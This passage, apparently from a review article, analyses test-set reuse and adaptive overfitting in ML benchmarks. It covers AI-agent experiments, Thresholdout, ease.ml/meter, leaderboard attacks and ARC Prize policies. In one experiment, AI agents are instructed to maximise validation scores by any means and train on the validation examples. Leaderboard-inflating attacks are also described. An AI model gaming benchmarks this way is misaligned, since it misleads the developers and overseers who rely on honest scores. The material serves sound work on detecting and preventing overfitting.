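The reproducers needed the descriptions to match the explorer. When Bertran and colleagues gave them a blank description on six datasets, the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt but never came close to its later ones. In the language-modelling task, a 16-token description was enough to match the explorer, but performance dropped sharply with eight tokens, when the description no longer included details such as the batch size.

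However, a reproducer succeeded if its visible score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, so a classifier with 89.3% accuracy would count as reproducing one with 94%. This threshold is strict enough to show that most of the improvement fits into a short description, but an optimism gap of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a description of up to 32 tokens can carry about 550 bits, so the guarantee allows an error of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 test items and six on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues point out that real descriptions use a much smaller range of technical shorthand, so 550 bits is too high. The guarantee applies only to the reproducer's model, and the explorer's model could have a larger gap.

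#### One-bit feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It could make at most 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the $j$-th improvement can follow at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ patterns of feedback. For the seventh, that is about 14 million patterns, or 24 bits, whereas fifty exact scores on 5,000 items could carry about 600 bits.

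This guarantee covers the explorer's own models. On 5,000 items, the basic 95% margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A tighter calculation gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification datasets.

The explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with exact scores on the holdout data of all eight datasets. There were three runs for each type of feedback, so a small loss could have gone undetected, but the exact scores clearly weren't essential. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between strategies whose effects were large enough to detect with one-bit feedback.

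On the five classification datasets, the visible and holdout scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points, far below the worst case. Bertran and colleagues describe these gaps as well inside their confidence intervals, but "well inside" overstates it for the largest gap, since no margin exceeded 2.5 points. For the final models, chance differences between the two sets have a standard error of at most about half a point, so if the 1.9-point gap belongs to one of those models, it probably includes some real optimism. Having many possible answers can't be the only reason the gaps are small, because the income and sentiment tasks have just two.

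#### Deliberate overfitting

If short descriptions capture only the useful part of a strategy, a reproducer should fail to match a score that comes from overfitting. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and their labels, and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. They also made some visible sets much smaller, with 200 images for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels to two of them. The explorers trained on the validation examples in every task.

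A checkpoint counted as overfitted if its visible score was more than 10% better than its holdout score in relative terms. The descriptions could be up to 128 tokens long.

| | Reproducer failed | Reproducer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (38 checkpoints) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted (64 checkpoints) | 6 | 58 |

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. A reproducer that never sees the validation examples should score about the same on them as on the holdout set. If its holdout score also matches the explorer's, an inflation of more than 10% will exceed the 5% limit for a successful reproduction. The six apparent false alarms may include milder overfitting, because a checkpoint with a 9% gap counted as not overfitted.

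More importantly, these agents had the validation examples themselves, not just scores. The experiment shows that a short description can't transmit a set of memorised answers, but not that the method would detect the subtle overfitting that builds up when an agent sees only scores. That overfitting might add one or two points and could fit into a short description.

#### What the agents already knew

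The short descriptions and the one-bit feedback limit only what the agents learn during the experiment. Claude Opus may have learned about public datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet during its original training, including which methods researchers had found to work well on them. Arora and Zhang's imaginary reader would need 100 bits to learn about batch normalization, but an AI agent already knows about it. The experiments therefore can't measure any overfitting built into the field's standard methods. The holdout sets can't reveal it either, because most of them are random halves of the same public evaluation data.

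Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the agents had memorised the validation data. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the descriptions became too short. Both observations suggest that the agents didn't know the best strategy in advance, though they could still have had some helpful knowledge. The reproducers also succeeded at all four checkpoints on synthetic gene-expression data, which is better evidence because the researchers generated the data themselves, so the agents are unlikely to have seen the labels. To test for memorisation more directly, the researchers suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

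## How large must a test set be, and how can its reuse be limited?

The error bounds from earlier sections can be turned around to give test-set sizes. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance, every visible score is within $\varepsilon$ of its population score with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The table also gives test set sizes for a margin of five percentage points.

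| How the developer uses the items | Items for ±2 points | Items for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fixed system | 4,600 | 740 |
| 100 fixed candidates | 10,400 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 fixed candidates | 16,100 | 2,600 |
| 100 adaptive candidates, a new set for each | 1.04 million in all | 166,000 in all |
| 100 adaptive candidates, one set, exact scores | 1.8 million | 250,000 |
| 100 adaptive candidates, one set, yes-or-no replies | 91,000 | 14,600 |
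| 100 adaptive candidates, one set, at most five "yes" replies | 31,000 | 4,900 |

Fixed candidates are cheap, since going from 100 to 10,000 adds only about half as many items again. Adaptive ones are expensive. Buying a new set for every step takes 100 sets of 10,400 items, because the guarantee has to hold for all 100 at once. Reusing one set and publishing exact scores takes even more by the simple counting argument, so that argument gives no reason to reuse anything. Methods that add noise to the replies can do better. Their worst-case cost grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, according to Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

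The methods in the last two rows limit what the developer learns. A hundred yes-or-no replies carry at most 100 bits, for which the description-length bound requires a test set of 91,000 items. If nearly all the replies are "no", they carry much less information. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, which stops answering after a fixed number of "yes" replies.

### Why typical cases need fewer items

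Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about a system's accuracy, and it overestimates the number of questions needed. For one system with a population score of 70%, the normal approximation gives a two-point margin with about 2,000 questions instead of 4,600. At 95% accuracy, fewer than 500 are enough.

With many candidates, the guarantee is also stricter than most developers need. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 equally good prompts and only wants the average optimism gap to stay below two points. At 70% accuracy, that takes about 3,300 questions if the prompts' errors are independent, and 1,300 if their correlation is 0.6, as it was for ImageNet models. If she compares just two prompts on the same questions and they disagree on 10% of them, about 960 questions are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within two points.

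The adaptive rows are the most pessimistic because they allow for a developer who reacts to every reply in the most damaging way. The smaller numbers in this subsection don't cover adaptive tuning, and they rest on assumptions about the candidates that the developer can check only roughly. These smaller numbers suit someone planning her own experiments, while an organiser who offers prize money has more reason to use a test set large enough for a guarantee.

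### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed the algorithm Thresholdout to make a holdout set reusable. The developer can study the training set freely but never sees the holdout set. The organiser chooses a threshold (such as one percentage point), an amount of noise and a budget $B$. Each time the developer submits a model, the software does the following.

1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to reply.
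2. Otherwise it calculates the model's scores on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score plus some noise, and reduces the budget by one.

At step 4, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise makes the replies *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any reply. A developer who relies on such replies can't fit her models closely to the quirks of particular items.

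Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all replies to $m$ submissions are within $\tau$ of the population score with probability at least $1-\beta$, until the budget runs out. The number of holdout items must be of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}.$$

The first factor is roughly the test set size that $m$ fixed candidates would need. The second accounts for the extra data that adaptivity requires, and it depends on how many submissions overfit the training set, not on the total number of submissions. A developer can therefore check a huge number of models as long as few of them overfit.

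#### A simulation without any signal

To show the danger of an ordinary holdout set, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, and gave every record a coin-flip label. They used half the records for training and half as the holdout set. An analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. She then built a classifier by adding up the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations, giving each the sign of its correlation.

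No classifier can beat 50% on coin flips, but this one scored over 63% on the training set and the holdout set alike. The result is an average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a point. Checking each attribute on the holdout set seems like a sensible precaution, yet it caused the inflation there. A random correlation that has passed the one-standard-deviation check averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so by the same reasoning as for the majority vote, the expected holdout accuracy is

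$$\Phi\!\left(1.5\sqrt{500/10{,}000}\right) \approx 63\%.$$

When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, her classifier hardly overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real link to the label, and she still found a good classifier.

#### Why organisers rarely use it

Most benchmarks still publish plain scores. One obstacle to changing this is the size of the holdout set required. For 100 submissions, a budget of ten, a two-point margin and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 345 million items. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their simulation needed only 10,000 holdout records. But the simulation used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires for a set of that size, so although it worked, the proof's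 guarantee did not apply.

The replies are also imprecise. With the simulation's threshold of four points, a reported accuracy could differ from the holdout score by up to four points, which is more than the difference between many competing systems.

The budget can run out quickly too. If a neural network has memorised its training data, its training score is nearly 100%, so almost every submission would exceed the threshold. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can replace the training score, so a developer could use the score on a separate validation set. The developer would still need a new holdout set once the budget ran out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler alternative that returns only yes-or-no replies and works for a wider range of hypotheses.

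### Budgeting feedback with ease.ml/meter

In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) present a development tool that applies the counting argument. They built ease.ml/meter for developers who kept asking how large their validation and test sets should be.

The developer can read every item in the validation set, but the test set is encrypted and only its labellers can see it. She first states the number of models she wants to submit, $T$, and how much error she can accept. The system calculates how many test items this requires. For each model, it returns one of $m$ signals, which shows roughly how far apart the validation and test scores are. The lowest signal, for example, might mean a gap of less than five points. After $T$ models, the system requests a new test set and releases the old one to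 the developer, who can use it as development data.

If the developer may react differently to each signal, she could submit at most $m + m^2 + \dots + m^T$ different models. That number replaces $k$ in the formula for fixed candidates. For ten models, five signals, a one-point margin and 99% confidence, Hubis and colleagues get these sizes:

| Feedback | Test items |
|---|---|
| A new test set for every model | 380,000 |
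| A signal for every model | 108,000 |
| Only the worst signal so far | 66,000 |
| Only the worst signal so far, with wider margins for the higher signals | 38,000 |

The last figure is as low as it would be for ten models fixed in advance. While the signal stays at its lowest level, the developer gets the same reply every time, so there are only ten models she could have submitted, and only those need the one-point margin. The drawback is that she learns little about her latest model from an unchanged signal, only that its gap is no worse than the worst one before.

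Hubis and colleagues also claim that a smaller test set is enough when two developers share the work without talking to each other. If each submits five models, giving a signal for every model (with the wider margins) requires 71,000 items instead of 100,000. But they describe the second developer as continuing from the first one's model, which earlier signals have influenced. The smaller test set seems justified only if the second developer starts from a model that doesn't depend on those signals.

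The system also needs a steady supply of labelled items from a source that doesn't change. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that many medical applications can't provide one.

### Practical limits on reuse

Most organisers use simpler measures, which protect different things.

| Measure | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser scores | The visible set, against tuning that adds up many small gains | Hides small real improvements |
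| Submission limits | The visible set, mainly against adaptive tuning | Slows honest development |
| Separate sets for search and final choice | The choice of system | Leaves fewer items for each purpose |
| Reserve set opened once | The reported score | Uses many labels for a single number |
| Scheduled replacement | Future scores, including against leaked answers | Needs new labels and breaks comparisons over time |

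Scores must be rounded quite coarsely for rounding to help, because the majority-vote attack still works despite rounding errors of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items and 4.5 for 500. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulated an attacker who made 8,000 queries on 200 items. Exact scores produced a gap of 3.24 on the paper's own scale. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37, and either rounding or the Ladder reduced it to zero. The simulation covered only one kind of attack. Coarse feedback may do little harm in ordinary use, since Bertran and colleagues found that AI agents did about as well with one-bit replies as with exact scores.

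A leaderboard that reports several tasks separately reveals much more about its test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that announcing only new records can fail to protect it when submissions can set records on many separate tasks. The number of tasks at which this happens grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random *router*, which sends each question to one of two models, and the final router followed a majority vote of the earlier ones. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. The attacker's final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials in the first version and 49% in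 the second. Allouah and Duchi used thousands of submissions in these attacks, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

*Submission limits.* Allowing 100 submissions instead of 1,000 cuts the inflation from a majority vote by about two-thirds, but the inflation from picking the best of a fixed list by only about a fifth. A limit for each team doesn't cap the total number of submissions, and if scores are public, every team can also learn from the others' results.

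AIRA2 kept its search data apart from the data used for the final choice. This prevents overfitting to the search data from biasing that choice, but the winner's score on the selection data is still biased upward. If five finalists each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score among them on 500 questions overstates the winner's accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. The developer needs a third set to report an unbiased score.

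If a system's accuracy is 70%, a reserve set of 500 questions gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, and 2,000 questions give about two. If the result disappoints the developer, she may be tempted to go back to tuning. She can allow for this by planning up to ten attempts, learning only whether each one passes, and stopping at the first pass. Since she makes a new attempt only when all the earlier ones have failed, there are at most ten systems she could test. Guaranteeing a two-point margin for all ten takes about 7,500 questions, compared with 4,600 for a single attempt.

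Replacing the test set removes whatever advantage people gained from the old one. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, generate a new benchmark from recent research articles every six months and use it once. Their main concern is contamination, but using each benchmark only once also prevents the problems caused by reuse. Automatic generation keeps the cost down, though it restricts the kinds of question the test can contain. When a benchmark changes, organisers can score some older systems on the new version to see how much harder or easier it is.

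### ARC Prize's private tasks

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers scored competitors' programs on 100 private tasks that stayed the same from 2019. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate that four competitions had released about 10,000 scores from these tasks, and call this a significant risk of overfitting. The estimate is rough, since their report also counts 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in 2024 alone, so either many entries received no score or the true total is higher.

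The theory supports their concern. With 10,000 fixed candidates and 100 tasks, the 95% margin is about 25 points. This shows only that overfitting is possible, and the published scores allow only a weak check of whether it happened. The winning 2024 entry scored 53.5% on the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 56.0% on a second hidden set of 100 tasks, which the organisers introduced only in 2024. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private tasks and 17% on the second set. Neither difference suggests heavy overfitting, though each has a standard error of five to seven points and the two sets may not be equally difficult.

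Reuse was only one reason for replacing the tasks. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of them, mostly by brute-force search, so the tasks were a poor test of reasoning. The organisers also lacked good data on human performance, the sets differed in difficulty, and the benchmark couldn't distinguish between systems near the top of the human range. The organisers began work on a successor in late 2021, when only one of the four competitions had taken place.

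ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. Because the difficulty changed, we can't use this drop to measure how much anyone had overfitted the old tasks.

The new competition uses different tasks for feedback and final scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks for the live leaderboard and 120 private tasks for the final result. ARC Prize (2025) planned to report that result only once, after the contest closed. In 2026, ARC Prize requires competitors to publish their code before they receive their official private scores, so they can't use those scores to improve the same entry. Later competitors could learn from the scores if the tasks stay in use. With 120 tasks, a final score still has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points.

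It is harder to protect the test set from commercial models because the organisers must send the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies not to retain the data and says they should not treat the evaluations as a development tool. It plans new versions of the benchmark roughly every year, but sets no numerical limit on how often a company can have its models tested.

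Under the policy, the organisers also use the public tasks as a check, accepting a new ARC-AGI-2 score from an outside developer only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other. That is a strict limit for so few tasks. If the tasks were independent draws, a system with a true score of 50% would exceed it about half the time through sampling error in the semi-private score alone.

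For the benchmark as a whole, the organisers watch whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. But the gap will also narrow when systems get close to 100% on both sets, so a narrowing gap becomes harder to interpret as models improve.
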